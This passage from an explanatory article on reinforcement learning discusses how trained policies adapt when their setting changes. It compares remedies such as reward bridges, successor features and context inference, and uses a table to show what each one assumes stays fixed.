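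But the method requires a reward that changes at nearly every step, because a reward given only at the goal doesn't show how to get there. It also works less well as the situation gets more complicated. When the point moved in six dimensions instead of one, the reward-based policy got 57% of the maximum reward instead of 99%. The reward also has to be available in the new setting. In the scanned buildings, the researchers calculated it from the robot's position relative to a recorded path, so a real robot would need some other way to determine its position.

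A robot could instead estimate the reward from its new camera. With 100,000 labelled images of the pole, this method scored 736. Estimating the full state from the same amount of data and feeding it to an ordinary policy scored 189, no better than acting at random. The reward is a single number, so it is much easier to learn than the full state, but someone still has to label those images with the correct rewards.

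### What has to stay the same

All of these remedies assume that something carries over unchanged, and they differ mainly in what that is.

| Remedy | What can change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Context inference | Which known setting applies, or whether it is new | The cues that distinguish the settings |
| Asking a person | Almost anything the person understands | The agent's ability to tell when it is unsure |
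| Varied training | Whatever the designers varied | The new setting has to resemble the training range |
| Matched examples | The body | The task and the way objects should move |
| Successor features | How much each feature is worth | The dynamics and what the features measure |
| Reward as a bridge | The observations | The dynamics, the actions and the reward |
| New examples for both models | Appearance and dynamics | What the person wants |

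Like the reward bridge, the camera repairs make an old policy usable again by dealing only with what it sees. Successor features handle changes in goals while the view of the world stays the same. Neither approach helps when actions start to have different effects, such as when the floor becomes slippery. Learning from new examples can handle more kinds of change, but the learner has to collect them in the new setting, where its mistakes may have serious consequences.

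A learner therefore has to know which part of the setting changed before it can choose a remedy, and it can't tell that from a fall in reward alone. If the robot at the fork starts getting less reward on the left, its motor may have worn down or the prize may have shrunk, and it can tell which only if it tracks the two separately.
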